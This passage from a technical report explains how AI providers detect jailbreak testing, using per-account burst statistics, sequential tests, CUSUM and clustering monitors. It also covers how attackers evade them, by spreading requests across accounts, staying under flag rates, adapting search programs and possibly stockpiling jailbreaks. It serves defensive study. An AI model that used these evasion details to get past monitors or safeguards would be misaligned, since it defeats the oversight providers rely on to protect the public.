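The case is about novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as having little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The search in the basic example would cost $33,330, slightly more than a novice could afford, but with 15-cent accounts it would cost about $5,100. So a mistake about the price of accounts could change the developer's conclusion.

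The greatest danger to the estimate is a jailbreak that someone else has already found, because a novice who gets hold of it skips most of E(r). The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that more people will try to evade a model's safeguards after release, so the developer has to keep testing, for example by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the ones it finds. In a simulation with invented but plausible inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, so a developer that could respond within a month would have had enough time.

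That margin exists because the simulated attacker needs weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and they call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can still use it to see which inputs deserve better measurement. It is of little use for assessing a well-funded group, which could pay for accounts that a novice could not afford.

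### Saving jailbreaks for later

Evaluations like this one depend on the attacks that testers and defenders have seen. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that they may not have seen the best ones. Using a jailbreak risks exposing it and making it useless, and the same jailbreak could be worth more next year because AI models are getting more capable. An attacker who can use it only once might therefore do better to wait.

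In the model, a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that the chance that it still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by the same amount in every period of τ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

U = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative. Here h is the jailbreak's half-life in months, and the essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI models can complete. The best delay is therefore zero for a half-life under about three months, and 13 months for a half-life of a year. After 13 months the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. METR's November 2026 estimate was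 about 3.6 months, which makes waiting slightly more attractive.

The result depends on how value grows. If value doubled every 4.3 months instead of rising by a fixed amount, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever. If value levels off once a model can do the job, there is no reason to wait beyond that point. Even if value keeps rising by a fixed amount, each increase is proportionately smaller for a model that is already useful. So the case for waiting weakens as models improve, and some of the saved jailbreaks should eventually appear.

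A more basic objection, which the essay partly concedes, is that attackers have a reason to save a jailbreak only if defenders patch what they see. If a provider leaves a known jailbreak working, attackers can use it now and reuse it on the next model. The evidence on patching differs between providers. Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique that Amazon's researchers found within weeks of Fable 5's launch. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreak prompts because, they say, providers patch the exact wording of widely shared ones. The ideas behind those prompts often still worked. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in the other four subject areas.

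Attackers don't need to save a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 if they can find another for $58. Saving one makes more sense against Claude or GPT, where finding another could cost thousands of dollars and require many accounts. The argument is therefore most plausible for the best-guarded models, whose developers would also be most likely to take a lack of successful attacks as a sign that their safeguards work.

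There is no direct evidence that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving them, as attackers do with secret software flaws, but it cites no case of this. A shortage of strong attacks could mean either that attackers are waiting or that they have nothing to use. A provider can learn more by paying people to look for jailbreaks, since a large enough reward gives someone with a saved jailbreak a reason to sell it.

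The model leaves out the need to retest a saved jailbreak. Providers change their classifiers and release new AI models, so the owner has to keep checking whether it still works. Each test risks revealing the jailbreak to the provider, although a few tests spread over a year would never form a burst.

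## Detecting bursts of suspicious requests from one account

A *burst* is a run of flagged or near-identical requests arriving far above the normal rate. Because a single flag is weak evidence, a provider has to decide how long the run must be before it acts. Waiting longer reduces the risk of accusing legitimate customers but gives the attacker more time to finish testing. Statisticians studied this trade-off long before AI jailbreaks existed, and their methods apply here with few changes.

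### What to count

Flags are the simplest thing to count. Classifiers usually produce a score and flag everything above a cut-off, so a provider can also count *near-misses*, the requests that score just below it. The attacker can't see these scores and learns only whether a request got through. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into levels of risk and acts against organisations that repeatedly reach the high levels.

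To count near-duplicates, the provider has to compare prompts. Microsoft advises its customers to store a *hash* of each prompt, a short code computed from the text, so that a security team can spot repeated prompts without keeping what people wrote. Identical prompts have identical hashes, so this would catch a script that sends "hi" thousands of times. But changing one letter produces a completely different hash, so this method would miss someone who rewords each attempt.

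*Shingles*, which are overlapping runs of words, work better on reworded prompts. A program cuts each prompt into runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two prompts share by the number of different runs in the two combined. A 20-word question has 16 such runs. Replacing a word in the middle changes five of them, so the old and new versions share 11 runs out of 21, or 52%. Google creates "anonymized shingles" from what customers send to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its model for security work, but doesn't explain how it compares them.

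Shingles can also reveal one exploit reused with many payloads. Two prompts that put different 20-word payloads into the same 300-word exploit share 88% of their runs. Many legitimate prompts look like this too, because an application built on a model usually puts the same long instructions in front of every user's question. The repeated frame becomes suspicious when the model would normally refuse the payloads. In network security, *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes how to detect worms by looking for computers that contact new destinations unusually fast. The equivalent here would be an account that keeps putting new payloads into the same frame.

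The order of requests matters when detecting refusals followed by rewording. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly for security testing, and after several refusals gradually steers the assistant towards malicious content. Honest users also reword refused requests, and OpenAI advises people whose permitted request was blocked to try again with a narrower scope. One rewording is therefore normal, and the provider has to look for someone who keeps rewording.

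### A fixed number of flags per hour

The easiest rule to run is a fixed limit on flagged requests within a set time. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* is a ready-made rule of this kind for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Every ten minutes, it searches the past hour for any user with more than one violation. Elastic warns that honest misunderstandings or overly strict policies can trigger it. A similar Microsoft rule looks for three or more violations in an hour.

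A fixed limit works badly when some accounts send far more requests than others. Suppose that 0.35% of an ordinary account's requests are flagged, independently of one another. An account that sends 20 requests an hour has about one chance in 430 of getting at least two flags in a given hour, and one in 18,000 of getting at least three. A coding agent that sends 200 an hour gets at least two flags in 16% of hours and at least three in 3.4%. If it runs day and night, its ordinary work would reach Microsoft's limit five or six times a week. A patient tester who draws only one flag an hour would never reach either limit.

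### Comparing an account with its own past

A provider can correct for volume by working out how many flags it would expect from this particular account. The number expected, λ, is the account's usual flag rate multiplied by the number of requests in the window. If flags arrive independently, their number roughly follows a *Poisson distribution*, and the chance of seeing k or more is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

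An account that sends 2,000 requests a day at a flag rate of 0.35% should get about seven flags. Twenty flags in a day would happen by chance about once in 22,000 days. An account that sends 20 requests a day should get 0.07 flags, and three in a day would be almost as unlikely as 20 on the busier account. The test therefore treats the two counts as similar evidence, which a fixed limit can't do.

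Ordinary monitoring tools already compare a measurement with its past values. Barking Iguana's blog post *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* describes an Amazon tool that learns from up to two weeks of data and allows for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. This comparison works well for detecting stolen keys, because a customer whose requests were rarely flagged suddenly has dozens flagged. It is less useful for new accounts, which have no history. If someone tests jailbreaks from the first day, the testing also becomes part of the baseline, so the provider needs to compare new accounts with similar customers.

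The calculation also assumes that the provider chooses the window in advance and checks once, at the end. A provider that recalculates after every request and stops at the first surprising result has many more opportunities to find one by chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) gives this as a reason for using sequential methods, since a test designed for a fixed time may not stay valid when someone checks it at every step. Waiting until the end of the day would keep the test valid, but the attacker could continue until then.

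### The sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the *sequential probability ratio test* for data that arrive one piece at a time. After each request, the provider calculates how many times more likely a tester would be than an ordinary user to produce the account's record so far. The provider flags the account if this ratio reaches an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next request. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) gives the upper limit as (1 − b)/a and the lower limit as b/(1 − a), where a is the acceptable rate of false alarms and b is the acceptable rate of misses. When the two possibilities are fully specified, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

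Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used the method to catch *port scanners*, people who try one network address after another in search of a vulnerable server. In records from two networks, their algorithm needed only four or five connection attempts to identify a scanner. Jung explains in *Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models* that the test works because scanners' connections succeed at a different rate from those of legitimate visitors. Jailbreak testers also fail often, but they have more control over how often, because a milder payload draws fewer flags.

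To apply the test to flags, suppose that 0.35% of requests from ordinary accounts draw one, and 20% of requests from testers. Both rates are assumptions. The provider accepts a false alarm on one ordinary account in 100,000 and is willing to miss 5% of testers. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a running score:

- each flag adds ln(0.20/0.0035) = 4.05;
- each unflagged request subtracts 0.22, because ln(0.80/0.9965) = −0.22;
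- the alarm sounds at ln(0.95/0.00001) = 11.46;
- the provider clears the account at ln(0.05/0.99999) = −3.00.

One flag outweighs about 18 unflagged requests. A tester's first requests might go like this:

| Requests | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Not flagged | −0.44 |
| 3 | Flagged | 3.61 |
| 4–6 | Not flagged | 2.95 |
| 7 | Flagged | 7.00 |
| 8–11 | Not flagged | 6.12 |
| 12 | Flagged | 10.17 |
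| 13–15 | Not flagged | 9.51 |
| 16 | Flagged | 13.56 (alarm) |

A tester's score rises by an average of 0.2 × 4.05 − 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.63, per request. Wald's approximation then gives an average of about 17 requests before the test reaches a decision. It ignores that the score rises in steps of about four and so usually ends well past the threshold. An exact calculation gives about 20 requests, and a false alarm on about three ordinary accounts in a million instead of ten. Most missed testers start with 14 unflagged requests in a row, which is enough to clear an account and has a 4.4% chance of happening to a tester.

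In the earlier estimate of how many accounts a search needs, half the attacker's requests were flagged and the provider closed each account at its tenth flag, after about 20 requests. This test would raise an alarm after about seven requests. If the provider closed each account at the alarm, the attacker would need about 100,000 accounts instead of 33,000.

The test is much slower when testers trigger fewer flags. If 2% of their requests are flagged and the provider tunes the test to that rate, each flag adds only 1.74 to the score and detection takes about 580 requests on average. The version tuned to 20% would not reliably catch such a tester no matter how long it ran, because its score tends to fall at any flag rate below about 5%. A provider can run both versions at once, but this produces more false alarms.

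At 20 requests a day, 580 requests take 29 days, which just fits into the 30 days for which Anthropic keeps records of its most capable models, but at ten a day they wouldn't fit. But a provider can store the score without the old prompts and update it after each request, even for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to retain. Near-duplicates are harder to handle this way, because the provider has to keep the earlier text or something derived from it, such as shingles.

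### Accounts watched without end

Wald's test ends with an alarm or an all-clear, but a provider has to keep watching because somebody could steal a cleared account later. Letting the score keep running would make detection too slow. After 1,000 ordinary requests, the score would be about −205, and a thief who then began testing jailbreaks on the account would need about 340 requests to raise it to the alarm threshold.

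The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + x_n)

Here x_n is 4.05 for a flagged request and −0.22 for an unflagged one, as before. However long an account has behaved well, its running total is at or slightly above zero when testing begins. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to look for jailbreaks that build up over several turns of a conversation. It traces the method to E. S. Page in 1954 and cites a later proof that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. The method also needs little computation. *SweepSketch* (2026), for example, detects network attacks with one running total and two fixed increments. Its assumed rates, 3.45% for normal traffic and 90% for attacks, are so far apart that it can raise an alarm at the second packet.

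With the alarm level set at 11.46, an ordinary account would set off a false alarm about once in 1.5 million requests, or once in about 600 years at 200 requests a month. Ten million such accounts would still produce about 1,300 false alarms a month. Raising the alarm level would reduce that number with fairly little extra delay, because false alarms fall exponentially as the level rises, while the delay grows only linearly. Raising it by 2.3 points would cut false alarms to about a tenth and let a tester with a 20% flag rate make about four more requests before the alarm.

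CUSUM only helps if the scores it adds up already contain a signal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a version that scores how harmful each turn looks, using 6,000 conversations with six models. It raised an alarm in 306 (12%) of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15% of the others, so an alarm was no sign that a jailbreak had worked. The attackers' turns did not look more harmful than ordinary ones, so their scores did not push the total higher. Counting flags across an account provides more signal while the attacker is still being refused, but it is also weak against someone who rarely draws a flag.

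### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 100 of a provider's ten million accounts belong to testers, and the provider runs the sequential test once on each. At the error rates it was designed for, the test catches 95 testers. It also wrongly accuses about 100 ordinary users, because one in 100,000 of ten million is 100. The chance that an alarm has found a tester is therefore

P(tester | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 100) ≈ 49%

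With only ten testers among the ten million, the share of flagged accounts that belong to testers falls to 9%, and with 1,000 it rises to 90%, even though the detector is the same. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate therefore limits how well an intrusion detector can perform. With 100 testers, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only five more of them, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would spare 90 innocent users.

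Constant monitoring lowers the share of alarms that are correct. If CUSUM produces 1,300 false alarms a month and catches all 100 testers, only one alarm in 14 is correct, although raising the alarm threshold would help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that set how long the operator waits before responding. For a provider of AI models, waiting is risky because a tester may need only a few more requests to succeed.

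### Legitimate users who draw many flags

These calculations treat flags as independent and all ordinary users as alike. In practice, flags cluster. A programmer who pastes the same file into ten requests may get ten false flags because of one function, and the test would count them as ten pieces of evidence when they are really one. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged requests would reduce this effect, but it would also hide a tester who makes every attempt in one long conversation.

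Security engineers, toxicologists and some others also get flagged repeatedly because of their work. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, all normal security work, because it can't yet give access only to people it knows are acting legitimately.

A small number of such users can cause far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that one account in 1,000, or 10,000 out of ten million, belongs to someone whose requests draw flags 10% of the time. The sequential test would trigger alarms on about 7,000 of these accounts (70%), compared with 95 testers, so only about one alarm in 75 would be correct. The provider might not anticipate the problem, because these users would raise the average flag rate only from 0.35% to 0.36%. Under CUSUM, nearly all of them would eventually trigger an alarm, most within the first hundred or so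 requests.

Heavy use can have a similar effect. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a model by querying it, warns that false alarm rates measured per query may understate the risk to heavy users. One part of its suspicion score depends only on the number of queries. That part adds 0.35 after 250 queries, and one of the alarm thresholds it tested was 0.6. The paper's simulated legitimate sessions ran to only 50 queries, enough to add 0.07 to the score, though it also looked separately at four kinds of heavy user.

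A provider could give such users their own baselines. If a toxicologist's normal rate is 10%, the test might look for a rise to 30%. With the same error rates, the test would then need about 70 requests instead of 17, and anyone who gained access to the toxicologist's account could send more suspicious requests before being detected.

The provider can also check whether the flagged requests reword one question or share one frame. Suppose that, among users who set off the alarm, 90% of testers but only 1% of legitimate users show such a pattern. The 95 testers and 7,100 legitimate users would shrink to about 85 and 71, so more than half of the remaining alarms would be for testers. These percentages are invented, and no provider has published the real ones, but they illustrate why it is worth checking how flagged requests are related as well as counting them. Authorised red-teamers would still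 be among the 71, because they do what a tester does.

### What providers say they do

The large providers all describe monitoring at account level. Microsoft gives the fullest list of factors. It scores Azure OpenAI customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour seems intentional and which way the trend is going, and it lists recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits even attempts to get around safety protections, so failed tests can count as violations. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a human reviewer may examine a Gemini API project that consistently shows suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says a customer can temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity passes certain limits.

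When an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky in cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. New risky activity extends the period of extra checks. This resembles a burst detector whose response continues after the burst ends, though OpenAI doesn't say which statistic it uses. OpenAI adds that a notice about these checks doesn't mean it has found a violation.

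How far back a provider can look depends on the model and the contract:

| Provider and service | What it keeps for abuse detection | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days |
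| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Only traffic that a classifier flagged | Up to 30 days |

Some customers are exempt from these rules. The two Bedrock entries come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The difference between them matters for detecting jailbreak testing because a store of flagged traffic contains the failed attempts but omits near-misses and the exploit that finally worked. An earlier version of the AWS page described a system that used classifier results to spot "recurring behavior" without storing any prompts.

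When Anthropic starts monitoring records in customers' own cloud storage, it will send any warnings to the customer, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company argues that data must be kept for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why that period should be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The article also notes that the customer will have to find staff to handle the warnings. A bank's security team may know which employees are running an authorised test, which Anthropic usually can't know.

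Burst detection also depends on what the provider treats as one account. An application with thousands of users may send all their requests through a single customer account. If it sends a million requests a month and 0.35% are flagged, that makes about 3,500 flags, and chance alone moves the total up or down by about 60, so another 20 from a tester would go unnoticed. OpenAI therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that applications attach a stable code to each user's requests. The code also lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole organisation. A separate Microsoft feature, which ranks individual users by a weighted abuse score, also relies on the application to identify who sent each request. Detecting testers who spread their requests over many accounts requires other methods.

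None of these documents gives the share of testers the monitoring catches or the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate security work and expects the effect on traffic to be small. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a customer who received a cyber-abuse warning during what they describe as ordinary software development. The customer appealed, but the reply did not identify the prompt or the rule involved.

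Providers have good reason to keep their alarm thresholds secret, because a tester who knew them could stay just below them. This reason applies much less to error rates, since a provider could report how many of its alarms were mistaken without revealing how many flags trigger an alarm.

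## Linking tests spread over many accounts

A detector that scores each account separately has to start again whenever an attacker opens a new one. In the earlier example, the sequential test needed about 20 requests on average to catch a tester. If the attacker instead spread the tests over a hundred accounts, with five requests from each, only about six accounts would reach the three flags needed for an alarm. The attacker could keep testing after the provider closed those six.

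To stop the search, the provider has to link the accounts, usually through shared network addresses, payment cards and devices. But Khilar (2026) points out in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a determined attacker can remove these clues, leaving only the text of the requests.

### How a clustering monitor works

Jailbreak tests tend to resemble one another, so a provider can group similar requests from all its users and check whether any group looks like an attack. It first converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

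Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, built a monitor that handles each request in four steps:

1. A safety classifier judges the request on its own.
2. An embedding model converts the request into an embedding, e.
3. The monitor compares e with the average embedding, c, of every existing cluster. The request joins the most similar cluster if the similarity is at least τ. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
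4. When a cluster reaches m members, a second language model reads a sample of them, starting with any that the classifier blocked. If it decides that the group is an attack, the monitor blocks the cluster and refuses every later request that joins it.

In symbols, the routing rule in step 3 is

j* = argmax_j cos(e, c_j); join cluster j* if cos(e, c_j*) ≥ τ, otherwise open a new one

Sabolić and colleagues set τ at 0.6 and m at 5. The table applies those settings to the bookshop chatbot that must never give away an ending. The similarities are invented, and every request comes from a different account.

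| Request | Highest similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Says the rule is suspended for a staff quiz, asks who killed the colonel | None yet | Opens cluster A |
| 2. Asks about Sunday opening hours | 0.12 | Opens cluster B |
| 3. Tells the staff-quiz story in other words | 0.88 | Joins A (2 members) |
| 4. Tells the story about another novel | 0.79 | Joins A (3 members) |
| 5. Wants a detective novel for a nephew | 0.51 | Opens cluster C |
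| 6. Says the manager has lifted the rule | 0.72 | Joins A (4 members) |
| 7. Tells the staff-quiz story at greater length | 0.84 | Joins A (5 members); the second model reads the group and the monitor blocks it |
| 8. Asks whether a novel ends happily | 0.63 | Joins A; the monitor refuses it |

No account sent more than one message, so a detector that counted flags per account would have found at most one for each. The method also wrongly included the eighth request in the blocked group, because an ordinary customer had asked something similar.

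The provider can adjust τ to reduce such mistakes, but only up to a point. Sabolić and colleagues found that a low threshold merged many harmless requests into large clusters that the second model then flagged, while a high one split the attack into clusters too small to review. Raising m from 2 to 20 left the false positive rate about the same and saved many calls to the second model, but a larger m also gives an attacker more attempts before any review.

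The monitor adapts an earlier one that Davis Brown and colleagues described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026). In the original, a first model gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A second model reviews the request if its score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if its cluster holds at least k earlier requests above a minimum score and the k highest scores add up to more than a set total. If k were 3 and the total 1.5, three requests scoring 0.55 each would trigger a review, though none of them would on its own. The verdict applies to the new request, so an innocent customer whose request lands in a suspicious cluster is still judged individually.

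Comparing each new request with cluster averages rather than every stored request keeps the method fast. A provider with a million stored requests in 10,000 clusters would make 10,000 comparisons for each new request. The second model is much slower, but it runs so rarely that about 99% of requests in Brown and colleagues' tests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

### Attacks divided between accounts

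Brown and colleagues designed their monitor to detect attackers who split a hacking task into innocent-looking jobs and give them to AI agents under separate accounts. They hid 50 such campaigns in ordinary traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with fresh traffic. For comparison, they ran a standard monitor that saw one conversation at a time. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the false positive rate was the share of benign conversations the monitor refused.

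| Benign traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times as much | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times as much | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

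Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The improvement is modest, and the false positive rates are high for a live service. In the heavier traffic, one run might contain 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% would wrongly interrupt about 400 benign conversations. Real attackers are far rarer than one in a hundred, which would worsen the same base-rate problem that affects single-account detectors.

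During two months of red teaming, six testers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, made more than 100,000 attack attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Some were ordinary jailbreaks that presented a forbidden task as code review or debugging. The monitor flagged these more often as related attempts built up in other sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack even after changing their user ID. The length of a single conversation mattered much less. The flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens (word fragments) and then levelled off.

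The failed attempts therefore helped to catch the later ones, which is useful to a defender trying to detect a search for jailbreaks. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Six people were behind the 1,159 IDs, about 190 each, so two similar requests were much more likely to have the same author than they would be on a public service.

The testers also attacked the monitor, which caught 82% of the sessions in which they tried to deceive the second model. They found that related requests could fall into neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by checking several nearby clusters at once, removing duplicates and showing the second model the most suspicious examples first.

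### Interrupting an automated search

Sabolić and colleagues tested clustering directly against programs that search for jailbreaks. They chose 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark and gave each program a fixed number of attempts to find wording that would get a request past the defence. One program was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Another, PAIR, had a language model rewrite the prompt after each reply. A third had a language model write new prompts without learning from earlier ones.

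| Search | Attempts per request | Success against the classifier alone | Success with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| New prompts without feedback | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

Clustering works here because it cuts off the attacker's feedback. A search needs some variants to get through and others to fail. Once the monitor has blocked the cluster, every variant that lands in it fails, so the attacker learns nothing from each block. On ten easier requests, the second model identified the attack within the first five queries. With the classifier alone, the search continued until it succeeded, which took up to about 12,000 queries.

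The monitor wrongly blocked 3.5% of benign requests, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. An ordinary user who sends 200 requests a month would have about seven refused instead of fewer than one. These errors would probably be spread unevenly, since someone whose regular work resembles a blocked cluster would be refused repeatedly. The real rate could also be higher, because the researchers had removed borderline prompts from their benign traffic.

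Sabolić and colleagues measured the success rates without any benign traffic, so the second model received only clusters made up entirely of attacks. In practice, it would have to recognise an attack with harmless requests mixed in.

Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. The defence used general-purpose models with written instructions instead of classifiers trained for the job. Strengthening PAIR raised its success rate to about 26%, but better instructions for the first classifier reduced it to 0% on 15 requests without blocking more benign requests.

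Attacks redesigned for this kind of defence still succeeded up to 100% of the time, and could also make it block more ordinary users. Clustering will probably stop an attacker who runs a published search program unchanged, but may not stop one with the skill to adapt it.

### Earlier attempts in image recognition

Researchers had been through a similar cycle with image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. Finding such a change without access to the classifier's internals can take thousands of queries with nearly identical pictures.

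Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for that sequence instead of judging each picture alone. Their detector kept a compressed version of every recent picture from an account. For each new picture, it calculated the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones and flagged an attack if that average was below a set limit. They chose the limit so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

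One standard attack took an average of 325,200 queries to succeed and triggered 6,377 detections. Another took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, just over the 50 pictures the detector needs before it can flag anything. Chen and colleagues assumed that the provider would close the account after each detection, so they measured how many accounts an attacker would need. Versions of the first attack designed to disguise their queries still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

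Their detector examined each account separately. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared pictures from all users, since an attacker with several accounts can carry progress from one to the next. Blacklight computes short codes from overlapping stretches of a picture's pixels and keeps a small set of them as a fingerprint. The codes resemble the word-based shingles that providers can use to compare prompts. Two pictures that share enough codes are probably versions of each other. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. It also refused over 90% of the queries in all but one type of attack, so opening new accounts did not help, and no attack succeeded.

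*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later showed that attackers who adapted to such defences could raise their success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a simple detector that sorts pictures into cells and treats two pictures in the same cell as versions of each other. Let F be the false positive rate, and let E be the probability that the attacker's change moves a picture out of its cell even if it started in the centre. The share D of altered pictures that the detector catches then satisfies

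D ≤ 1 − E(1 − F)

If E is 50%, the detector can catch at most 50.05% of altered pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and at most 55% at a false positive rate of 10%. Looser matching would lower E but also put more unrelated pictures in the same cell. The bound matters less for a long search than for a single query. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each query, an attacker would get ten in a row past it only about once in a thousand tries.

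Ordinary users seldom upload nearly identical pictures, which gave image defences another advantage over text monitors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) mentions an exception, stills from a security camera, which a detector could easily mistake for an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that relying on one close match is unstable for the same reason. With language models, similar requests are routine. A whole class asks about the same homework, and every customer of an application sends the same template, so the newer monitors use a second model to read the group of requests before blocking anything.

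### Ordinary users who look coordinated

Khilar used real chat records to measure how much of a problem these similarities cause. The attack was *model extraction*, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a copy. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose subjects shifted together. On 17 weeks of records not used to design it, it caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost none.

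However, Khilar found that ordinary users set the bar. In any given week, the monitor can pick out a campaign only if its accounts look more coordinated than every innocent group does. Suppose that an innocent group which behaves exactly like the campaign turns up in a fraction π of weeks. A monitor that raises false alarms in no more than a fraction α of weeks can then catch the campaign with a probability of at most

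α / π

In Khilar's tests, harmless groups running a standard set of mathematics problems from several accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. For jailbreak testing, the equivalent would be a university laboratory running a public jailbreak benchmark from its students' accounts. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor will catch at most 10% of campaigns.

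Attackers are also harder to detect when they hold a small share of a service's accounts. They held between 14% and 50% of the accounts in the successful tests, and Khilar found no usable detector when they held 2.5% or less. The 33,000 accounts in the earlier estimate would be 0.33% of a service with ten million. Variants of one jailbreak share wording as well as a subject, so they should be easier to pick out than extraction requests. But Brown and colleagues' results in heavier traffic suggest that large numbers of ordinary users would still make detecting them harder.

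The most encouraging result came from combining text with other evidence. When Khilar's monitor was given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it could use the similarity of their requests to recover 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. The test was easier than real use, because the monitor was also given the campaign's size and used a threshold chosen with hindsight. Still, the result suggests that a provider should follow up even a partial lead. If a shared payment card links ten accounts, searching for similar requests may reveal another twenty.

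### When nothing links the accounts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do without account information in *TwinGate*. Their system handles harmful tasks that an attacker has split into harmless-looking questions, which may seem to have little in common. For instance, questions about old wiring and the heat of electrical cords could both belong to a plan to burn down a house for the insurance.

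An ordinary embedding wouldn't put those questions close together, so the researchers trained one that would. Training moves questions from the same harmful plan closer together and away from benign questions. It doesn't pull benign questions toward each other, because harmless users with a common interest might then look like they were conspiring.

TwinGate also uses an ordinary embedding to find requests that nearly repeat an earlier one, and gives them the earlier verdict. It blocks any other request that the trained embedding places very close to an earlier one. In tests on plans not seen during training, it interrupted more than 76% of them while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. It did even better against a live attack program, whose success rate fell from 99% to 9%. The program's failed attempts went into TwinGate's memory and made the next ones easier to recognise.

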